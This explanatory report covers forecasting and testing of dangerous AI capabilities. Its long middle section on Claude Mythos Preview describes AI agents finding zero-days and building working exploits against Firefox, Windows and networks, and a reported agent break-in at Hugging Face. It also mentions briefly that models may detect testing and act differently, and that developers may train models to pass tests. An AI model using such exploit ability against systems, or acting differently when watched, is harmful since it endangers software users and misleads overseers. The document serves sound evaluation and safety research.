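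Epoch's finding that no model could do its staff's work gives limited reassurance about hacking. An attacker gets clear feedback that research planning lacks, since a password either works or doesn't, and does not need to meet an employer's standards. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, months before Epoch's finding. Attacks still require judgement, for example in choosing which machine to target or how to avoid a watchful defender, and poor judgement could stop an agent that has all the technical skills. Feedback is much slower for an agent that helps to design a biological weapon, because somebody has to do the laboratory work before the agent can learn whether its advice was right.

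## Can a dangerous capability be foreseen, or found in time?

Developers can predict a new model's average error quite accurately and can sometimes predict its score on an established test, but nobody can yet predict when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill. Tests on the finished model are a better guide, but showing that a model has a skill is much easier than showing that it lacks one, so a developer may add safeguards before it knows whether a model needs them.

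### Why the average is easier to predict than a single skill

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) observes that scaling laws make larger models a safer investment, since a company knows roughly how much its spending will lower the prediction error. But the company does not know which skills the improvement will include. The paper compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than the conditions on any one day.

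A model's overall error is a weighted average of its errors on different kinds of text:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

Here L₁ is the error on one kind of text and w₁ is that kind's share of all the text. Suppose working exploits make up one token in a million. If the model's error on exploits falls from 3 to 1, the chance it typically gives to the correct next token rises from 5% to 37%. Its overall error, which might be around 2, falls by only 0.000002.

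Ganguli and colleagues found the same mismatch in test scores. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30% on the exam MMLU, little better than guessing, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. A family of Google models for writing programs barely improved over a hundredfold increase in size, but going from 68 to 138 billion parameters raised the share of correct programs from 6% to 13%. Researchers dispute how sudden such changes are, but either way, a simple extrapolation from the small models would have underestimated the large ones.

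### Forecasting the score on a particular test

Researchers have also tried to forecast test scores directly. A common method is to train several small models, record each one's prediction error x and test score y, and fit a curve such as this one:

y = a·e^(cx) + b

The constants a, b and c differ from test to test. If the curve fits well, researchers can estimate a much larger model's score from its expected error.

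*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found a close fit of this kind for only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another. Among other differences, the first study gave the models fewer answers to choose from. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models were too similar to one another. Lourie and colleagues think that better methods may overcome some of these problems. Their 39% comes from standard tests of skills such as reading and common sense, so it is not an estimate of how many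 dangerous skills developers could forecast.

Several groups tried to make better predictions in 2026. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best score developers can expect after refining a model pretrained with a given amount of computing power. Using results from about 7,000 models on six tests, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below at each amount of computing power, and fitted an S-shaped curve to these limits. They would expect a model pretrained with 10²⁴ operations, for example, to reach at most about 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

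Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curves to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, the limit kept rising, so curves fitted to older models became too low. Forecasts of hacking may also be too low, because hacking probably resembles mathematics more than it resembles a test of knowledge. It requires long reasoning, and a computer can often check the result. They also compared models only within the range of computing power that the older models had covered, so the check provides little evidence about a model larger than any before it.

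In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models an expert's solution to a problem and measured how well they predicted each next token. The experts in these experiments were stronger language models. One measure was how often the expert's token was among the five the model rated most likely. A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to follow the solution, so these measures can detect progress while the test score is still zero.

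A combination of these measures produced a ranking of 18 models on hard reasoning tests that had a correlation of 0.81 with their true ranking, where 1 would be perfect. Ranking the models by prediction error gave only 0.36. Patel and colleagues also used the first 80,000 steps of one model's training to forecast its scores on ten easier tests after 1.4 million steps. Their forecasts were typically off by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from prediction error and 5.5 for forecasts from computing power. But their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, and they tried this forecast on only one model, which had 7 billion parameters.

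In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict a model's test scores after the first 20% of a training run. Its inputs are the model's scores up to that point and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens. Across 66 tests, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves that predict scores from the model's average prediction error. The network also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores. They contained 77.6%, so its uncertainty estimates were fairly good. The models in this study had at most 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial ones.

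A forecast at that stage would let a company stop a worrying training run before using most of the computing power. But someone first has to think of the skill and build a test for it. A developer worried about attacks on web browsers could collect expert exploits and measure how well each new model follows them. The method from Patel and colleagues seems promising for this, although they did not try it on agent tasks.

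### Forecasting the whole field

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The best models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year.

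Epoch AI fitted the newer trend to 13 record-setting models, and each scored within about two points of it. The table shows four of these models and one later model.

| Model | Release | Score | Score expected from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
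| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

Epoch AI reported the last score in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). The score is six points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it, and at the upper edge of the range that had a 90% chance of containing the next record. The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the index later that month, so the high score was not limited to one company.

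The change in 2024 was a much bigger surprise. Extending the older trend to November 2026 gives a score of about 146, which is 28 points too low. That trend held until developers found a better way to train models. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new training method could also make their own curves obsolete.

People's forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low as well. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The largest errors came from the general public and from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

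Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but still greatly underestimated how good models would become at mathematics, predicting that they would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

Past underestimates are a reason to prepare for dangerous skills sooner than a typical forecast suggests, but the next forecast could err in the other direction. After METR published a report in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up AI research, many people sharply revised their forecasts of when much more powerful systems would arrive. Zvi, in *AI #194*, took the danger seriously but thought people had revised their forecasts too much, and warned them not to treat such predictions as assurances.

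### Why a trend does not date a dangerous skill

Suppose a forecaster knows that an AI agent needs an index score of exactly 168 to be able to shut down a power grid, and wants to predict when one will first reach it. Epoch AI's 90% range for November 2026 was almost ten points wide, which is about eight months of progress at 14 points a year. In reality, the forecaster would not know the required score. If it could be anywhere between 160 and 180, that would add up to another 17 months of uncertainty.

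There may not even be a single required score, because models with equal scores can have different strengths, as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did on Epoch AI's own work. For example, if an index is a simple average of 50 tests, a model that goes from 0% to 80% on the only hacking test gains 1.6 points overall. A model with no hacking ability could easily make up that difference on the other tests.

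OpenAI has suggested another way to track general progress, which Zvi describes in *AI #197*. In December 2026, it shared the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average prediction error, so it would not show when a model had learned to write exploits either.

General trends are more useful for deciding when to test. If a new model scores six index points higher than expected, its developer has good reason to repeat the hacking tests, even if the previous model did badly on them.

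### Bringing out what a model can do

Once a model exists, its developer can test it directly for a dangerous skill. The result depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools or extra training that testers use to bring out what the model can do. Poor elicitation may leave a capability overhang, meaning ability that the model has but nobody has yet brought out.

GPT-3 had a large overhang. Many months after OpenAI built it, researchers showed that it performed significantly better if it wrote out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Suppose someone asks a model for the total price of 14 tickets at £9 and 6 tickets at £5. A model that answers immediately has to produce £156 in one step, while a model that first writes down £126 and £30 then only has to add them. The technique didn't change GPT-3's parameters, so the model already had the ability.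 Shevlane and colleagues use this case to show that even the research community can be unaware of what a model can do.

Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes an account of GPT-3 by Dario Amodei, who was a vice president at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. During training, OpenAI noticed skills it had not expected, such as speaking Italian and programming in Python. It learned that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript only when a user tweeted about it after the release. Amodei concluded that a developer has to release a model to a million people to discover some of its abilities. This would be a terrible way to discover that a model can help make weapons, because the public would already have access to it.

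The overhang is larger for some skills than others. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained base models were already close to the best refined models on tests of knowledge, but far behind on mathematics and following instructions. A poor score from a base model is therefore less reassuring for skills that depend on reasoning than for knowledge.

Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing models with and without tools, using extra training to bring out hidden abilities, and repeating the tests throughout development. A developer that tests only the final version may miss abilities that safety training has hidden. This matters most for open-weight models, because users can train them further and may be able to undo the safety training.

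Even good elicitation cannot easily show that a skill is absent. Suppose an agent fails all 300 of its attempts to break into a test network. If its true success rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of failing every time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The testers can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who made 300 attempts with the same prompts and tools as the testers would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

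### What tests can miss

Testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. Shevlane and colleagues expect this to become a bigger problem as models improve, because a highly capable model could find routes to harm that had not occurred to anyone. Users also find uses that a developer did not intend. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any topic. A safety test limited to fantasy role-playing would have missed most of what the model could do.

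Some properties are hard to find even when testers look for them. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. Small models can also be a poor guide to large ones. On some tasks, performance gets worse as models grow and then improves again, so a developer that tested only the smaller models might expect performance to keep declining.

Other risks depend on what happens outside the model. An agent that cannot break into a network by itself might succeed a year later by using a newer model as a tool. Testers might also overestimate society's resilience. If hospitals are slow to install software updates, for example, an agent that can exploit only well-known flaws is more dangerous than testers would infer from its score.

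Shevlane and colleagues also worry that people will trust the tests too much, and that a good result will persuade a company to release a dangerous model. Developers could make this worse by training a model to pass, either deliberately or because the test questions had leaked into its training data. Shevlane and colleagues compare deliberate cheating to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They suggest keeping some tests private, letting outsiders carry out audits, and releasing models gradually while watching how people use them. A gradual release works only if the developer keeps control of the model, because a company cannot take back a model's parameters once it has published them.

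The tests are still worth running, because a developer that finds a dangerous skill can act on it, even if the same tests would have missed a different one. But tests that find no dangerous skills don't prove that the agent has none.

### Setting the alarm below the danger level

Some developers set capability thresholds in advance. A threshold specifies a level of ability, such as being able to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will apply to a model that reaches it. Setting thresholds early makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad test result just before a launch.

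The alarm should go off before a model becomes dangerous, because tests take place only at intervals and may understate what the model can do. A rough formula for the alarm level is:

alarm level = danger level − rate of improvement × (time between tests + time to prepare safeguards) − elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is how much higher the model would score if someone brought out its full ability. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can score 50% on a hacking test. Scores are rising by 5 points a month, the developer tests every three months, safeguards take two months to prepare, and the elicitation gap is 10 points. The alarm level is then 50 − 5 × (3 + 2) − 10 = 15%.

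If scores rise by 10 points a month instead, the formula gives a negative number, so no alarm level is low enough. The developer would have to test more often or prepare the safeguards before seeing any sign of danger. A sudden jump in ability would create the same problem.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, before it had determined whether the model required them. The safeguards are required if a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had been able to clearly rule this out for its earlier models, but not for Opus 4.

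The safeguards made it harder to steal the model's parameters and to use the model for work on such weapons. Anthropic called the decision precautionary and provisional. At the same time, it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the stricter safeguards.

### Is this kind of precaution justified?

The main argument for precaution is that a needless safeguard usually costs much less than a missing one. Suppose safeguards cost $20 million, including the inconvenience to legitimate users, and would prevent half the damage from a $10 billion disaster. They are worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 0.4%, since 0.4% of $5 billion is $20 million. A developer can therefore justify safeguards without thinking that a model is probably dangerous. It can also relax a filter that turns out to be unnecessary, but it cannot undo the theft of a model's parameters.

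Acting early also gives the developer practice. Anthropic argued that it could use the experience to improve its defences and make them less of a nuisance to users. If a company first turns on its filters when a model is definitely dangerous, it will discover their faults when it already needs them to work.

One objection to restricting a model because "we cannot rule it out" is that a cautious enough company could restrict every model it makes, since no number of failed attempts proves that a model lacks a skill. Users and governments would then learn nothing about a model from its strict safeguards. This was not yet a problem in May 2025, because Anthropic still distinguished between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. To keep the distinction meaningful, a developer needs some positive reason for concern, such as a score close to the threshold or a rapid improvement since the last model.

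One company's precautions may also achieve little if its competitors do not follow. If an equally capable model without safeguards becomes available six months later, the safeguards will have delayed the danger by only six months. That delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use it, for example to repair software flaws.

The company that sells the model also has a conflict of interest, because it decides whether the evidence is good enough. It may play down a danger to avoid delaying a release, or exaggerate one to make its product seem more powerful. Outside auditors with proper access to the model would reduce both problems, but Shevlane and colleagues noted in 2023 that there were not yet enough of them.

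Anthropic's decision still looks reasonable, mainly because it was narrow. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with a nerve agent, so a filter on that subject inconveniences few users. But defenders against hacking need much of the same help as attackers, so a broad filter on hacking would leave them with weaker tools. If a developer can't rule out that a model has a dangerous hacking ability, giving the model to vetted defenders first may be better than blocking security work for everyone.

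## Did Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability emerge unplanned?

Much of Mythos Preview's hacking ability was probably unplanned, but only Anthropic has the training records that could confirm it. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it reported that Mythos Preview could turn software flaws into working attacks far more often than earlier models. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, but an outside researcher suspected that it had. Moonshot has since shown that a model can become good at hacking even after its developer tries to remove hacking from the later stages of training, though Moonshot's model is weaker than Anthropic's.

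### What the model could do

Anthropic had tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, only a month before. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. They then gave the model these vulnerabilities and asked it to exploit them. To succeed, it had to read and write a file on the target computer, which a web page should never be able to do. It succeeded only twice in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000 in total.

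In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview. The model produced a working exploit 181 times. In 29 more runs, it gained partial control of the program without completing an attack.

Many of the 181 successful runs must have exploited the same bugs, because Opus 4.6 had reported only 112 to Mozilla, Firefox's developer. The target was a test program that imitated part of Firefox without its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. An exploit that worked there could not, on its own, have taken over a real user's machine. Both models had the same target, however, so the comparison between them is fair.

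A broader test used about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that automatically searches open-source software for bugs. Each model tried each of roughly 7,000 entry points into this software once. Anthropic graded the worst crash on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next.

| Worst crash | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
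| Tier 1 or 2 | About 250–275 | 595 |
| Tier 3 or 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview gained full control of ten targets, only about one for every 700 entry points. But all ten were fully patched, and an attacker who can make thousands of attempts needs only one to succeed.

Carlini and colleagues also directed the model to find and exploit zero-days, and it did so in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw it found was 27 years old and would let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

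The model scanned the core of the Linux operating system several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but Linux's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them. Its only successful attacks on Linux started from an ordinary user account on the same machine.

Outsiders could check little of this at first. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic kept the details secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports, which don't reveal their contents. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use its fingerprint to verify that the company already had it in April.

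The AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview. The model succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level puzzles, which require breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model had completed any of these puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview also completed the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

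### Was it a jump?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index. The index mainly tracks how well a model exploits flaws, because most of the benchmarks measure that. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good would have arrived in about November 2026.

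OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead of the trend, yet some people had argued that it was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Other tests were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. On a harder test, the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system, the April version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and every other model failed.

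Much of the rise from 2 successful runs to 181 probably comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which turns a moderate improvement at each step into a large increase in complete exploits. A lead of seven months may therefore be enough to explain the rise.

*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gave models recent security patches for Firefox and Windows. A patch shows what the developer changed, so an attacker can use it to work out where the flaw was. The models first had to crash the unpatched software and then turn the crash into a complete exploit, and the study measured both steps.

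| Model | Firefox crashes (18 patches) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (21 patches) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

Mythos Preview was only slightly better at causing crashes, and Anthropic's models had already been improving at this. Opus 4.5, for example, could crash Firefox with only 2 of the 18 patches. Mythos Preview was much better at building complete exploits. In several Windows trials, Opus 4.8 built most of the parts of an exploit but could not put them together, so it scored zero.

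Some of the jump remains even with finer scoring. ExploitBench scores 16 separate abilities involved in attacking the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Cheng and colleagues report that earlier models made some progress inside its sandbox, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape. It then ran code of its choice using 21 of the benchmark's 41 flaws. No other model did this for any flaw with the same harness, although one did it for two flaws with its own specialised software.

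Another of their tests shows a much smaller lead. It measures how much simulated money models can steal by exploiting 12 recent flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Among recent Anthropic models, the amount had been doubling every 0.7 months, and at that rate a 75% increase takes less than three weeks.

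Other models were also improving quickly from a very low level. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, the company's set of complete attack scenarios. By June, Epoch AI listed Mythos Preview at 29.2% and Opus 4.8 at 16.6%. Mythos Preview looks like a real acceleration in a skill that was already improving. It looked more sudden than it was because an exploit works only if every step is right, so a developer that tracked only completed exploits would have had very little warning.

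### Was it better at finding flaws too?

Before an attacker can exploit a flaw, someone has to find it. Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, because no public test of this skill was still hard enough to distinguish between the best models.

Discoveries certainly surged. The number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 in June, roughly three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview.

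Higher spending could explain much of this. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Suppose an older model finds one serious flaw for every $5,000 its users spend. If they raise their spending from $1 million to $10 million a month, they could find up to 2,000 flaws a month instead of 200 with the same model.

A search of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provides some evidence that Mythos Preview itself was not much better than earlier AI tools. The developers had reportedly already searched their code with several of these tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But even a much better tool would find very little if the code had few flaws left. The result shows that the earlier tools had done a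 good job on curl, but it is weaker evidence of how Mythos Preview would compare with them on less thoroughly searched code.

AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This suggests that the knowledge needed to understand those flaws was already common. But recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system, where a model has to decide where to look and dismiss thousands of harmless oddities.

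Epoch AI thinks the improvement may lie mainly in sorting real flaws from false alarms and judging which flaws are serious. A model that can write an exploit can prove that a flaw is real, so people don't have to investigate it. Carlini and colleagues had experts review 198 of Mythos Preview's reports, and the experts' severity rating exactly matched the model's in 89% of cases.

### Project Glasswing and the models that caught up

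Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to a limited group of technology companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, so they could fix important software before other models reached the same level of hacking ability. The company also planned to develop safeguards that block dangerous requests and to test them on a less capable model.

A head start was useful because repairs were slow. Experts had to confirm the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's developers, who then had to write patches. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April without effective safeguards, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while almost all of them were still unpatched.

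In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at this level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. On some tests, this happened sooner. In July, the British institute and its American counterpart reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step network attack. The two best had succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, about twice as often as Mythos Preview in April. On ExploitBench, the most capable models could run code of their choice for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, compared with 21 for Mythos Preview.

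The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so members of the public would have found it harder to use these abilities.

Safeguards are much weaker protection for open-weight models. When the two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It was considerably less skilled than the best closed models, but it completed the network attack once in 10 attempts. Another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could exploit flaws in Firefox after Firefox's developers had published the fixes but before users received them. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that it did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each.

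This limits how much a restricted release can achieve. Attackers can use each patch from Project Glasswing to find the flaw it fixes. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit less than an hour after receiving a patch, while users typically waited 19 days for the repaired version. The project therefore helps most where people install updates quickly, and it can leave older equipment that nobody updates more exposed than before.

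### Did Anthropic train it to hack?

The answer matters for other developers because, if general training in programming is enough to produce this skill, any company that improves its coding agent may also make it better at hacking. A company can avoid the skill if it requires special training, by leaving that training out.

Carlini and colleagues write that the model's hacking abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them.

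A developer can expect an ability to appear without planning it. In March, Ben Asher and colleagues had warned that models were unlikely to remain much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them, and Anthropic tested for the skill regularly.

In April, an AI researcher with no inside information proposed a different explanation, that Mythos Preview was probably the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. The researcher argued that hacking suits this kind of training because there is plenty of free software to practise on and a computer can easily check whether an attack worked. Anthropic already had the systems for training coding agents, and it could have adapted its own safety tests into training tasks. The model's scores also rose most in hacking, quite a lot in programming, and less in most other subjects. The researcher thought such an uneven pattern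 usually comes from training aimed at one skill.

The first part of this argument shows only that Anthropic could have trained the model this way. The uneven scores are better evidence, but general improvement could produce them too. Hacking is similar to programming, and all-or-nothing scoring makes any improvement in hacking look larger.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 provides some evidence for the conjecture. It did well on general tests but could not exploit any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run code of its choice, so general ability does not automatically bring skill at exploitation. But K3 may be unusual. The Decoder links its weak hacking results to allegations that Moonshot trained its models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. A model that learned to imitate another on ordinary tasks might do well on general tests without becoming as good as the other model at tasks it had not imitated.

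Other companies caught up, but this does not help much to decide between the explanations, because they could have done so by improving their coding agents in general or by training them to hack.

### What Moonshot's experiment adds

Moonshot's work on K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, is the closest thing to a direct test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that hacking skill rose steadily as Moonshot increased this training. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

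Moonshot removed this material from the version it released, and compared that version with one that had kept it. The company's test gives an agent a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The agent has three attempts to run code of its choice with the software's defences turned on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the score for K3.

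| Model | Tasks solved | Successes per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 0.5 |
| K3.1 Pro, security material removed | 81.0% | 4.3 |
| K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% | 9.5 |

The released version kept 47.7 points of the 57.2-point improvement over K3, or 83% of it. That percentage understates the effect of removing the security training material, because the fuller version was already close to the maximum score. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The rest of the training multiplied the number of successes per failure by about 8.5 compared with K3, and the security material multiplied it by a further 2.2.

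This is good evidence that a model can get much better at hacking without its developer aiming for that. It makes Anthropic's account more believable and weakens the argument that a big improvement in one skill must come from training on that skill. But the filtered model may still have seen some security material, so the 81% does not measure what a model could do with no exposure to hacking.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether general training could produce a model as good as Mythos Preview. In Hacktron's *php2shell*, a researcher at a security company gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to an isolated copy of a realistic website. Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model in the same family as Mythos Preview, succeeded in about three and a half hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. K3.1 Pro never completed the first step. This was only one target,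 but it suggests that a model can score 81% on Moonshot's own test and still be far behind the best models on a harder task.

Moonshot's experience also suggests a third explanation, between the other two. Its model had practised security tasks, although Maier says nobody had set out to train it to hack. If the same thing happened at Anthropic, the company could truthfully say it had not explicitly trained these abilities, even though practice on security tasks had contributed to them.

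This kind of mixture seems the most likely explanation. Anthropic's researchers were in a position to know about any large programme of attack training, and their statement is hard to reconcile with one. But the word "explicitly" does not rule out a smaller amount of security practice, and Moonshot's results suggest that even incidental practice can make a noticeable difference.

### What would settle the cause

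Anthropic could resolve much of the dispute by disclosing how many of Mythos Preview's training tasks involved security, how much computing power it used on them, and whether any rewarded a working exploit. It could also publish the hacking scores of copies of the model saved during training. If the scores rose together with general programming ability before the model trained on any security tasks, that would support the company's account. A sharp rise soon after those tasks began would count against it.

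An experiment would give stronger evidence. Anthropic could train three copies of the same pretrained model, one with all security material removed, one with the ordinary mixture of tasks, and one with added practice at attacks. Each copy should receive the same amount of training, with other programming tasks replacing any removed. The researchers would then test all three on flaws discovered after the training data ended, so that none could rely on memory.

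| Main cause of the hacking skill | Expected result |
|---|---|
| General programming and reasoning | All three copies have similar scores |
| Security material in the ordinary mixture | The copy without it scores far below the other two |
| Deliberate practice at attacks | The copy with added practice scores far above the other two |

Moonshot has already compared the ordinary and filtered mixtures for its own model, but it has not made the comparison with deliberate attack training. Outsiders could run all three versions on an open-weight model, although the result might differ for a more capable one. Only Anthropic can run them on the pretrained model behind Mythos Preview, and it would have to keep the attack-trained copy as secure as any other dangerous model.

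## How far have other dangerous capabilities come?

AI has also improved at biology, persuasion, copying itself, AI research and codebreaking, but these skills are further from causing extreme harm than hacking is. The best evidence is on persuasion, where AI has beaten expert humans in large experiments. In biology, models outscore specialists on written tests, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices.

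### Biology

Götting and colleagues built the Virology Capabilities Test (2025) from questions about why a laboratory experiment has failed and how to fix it. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether this kind of knowledge helps a beginner in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using one that isn't known to cause disease. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The staff who judged the results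 did not know who had used AI.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the AI group got further on average and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

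The trial could have missed a real effect because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had really raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The null result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but a smaller increase in the number who succeeded could still matter a great deal if some of them meant harm.

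A likely reason for the different results in the written test and the trial is that the test supplies a clear question in technical language, while a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. The difference can't be put down to weak models, because the novices could use o3. In the trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials for one task, and the AI group requested the right ones no more often than the other group. Some of the work also depends on manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Poor use of the models may have contributed too, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

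AI helps novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the study had 57 participants and used models of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. It also lists a trial in which Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with stricter safeguards as a precaution, improved people's results 2.53-fold. An earlier laboratory trial with only eight people found no evidence of a benefit, and another with ten found a trend in AI's favour that was too uncertain to rely on.

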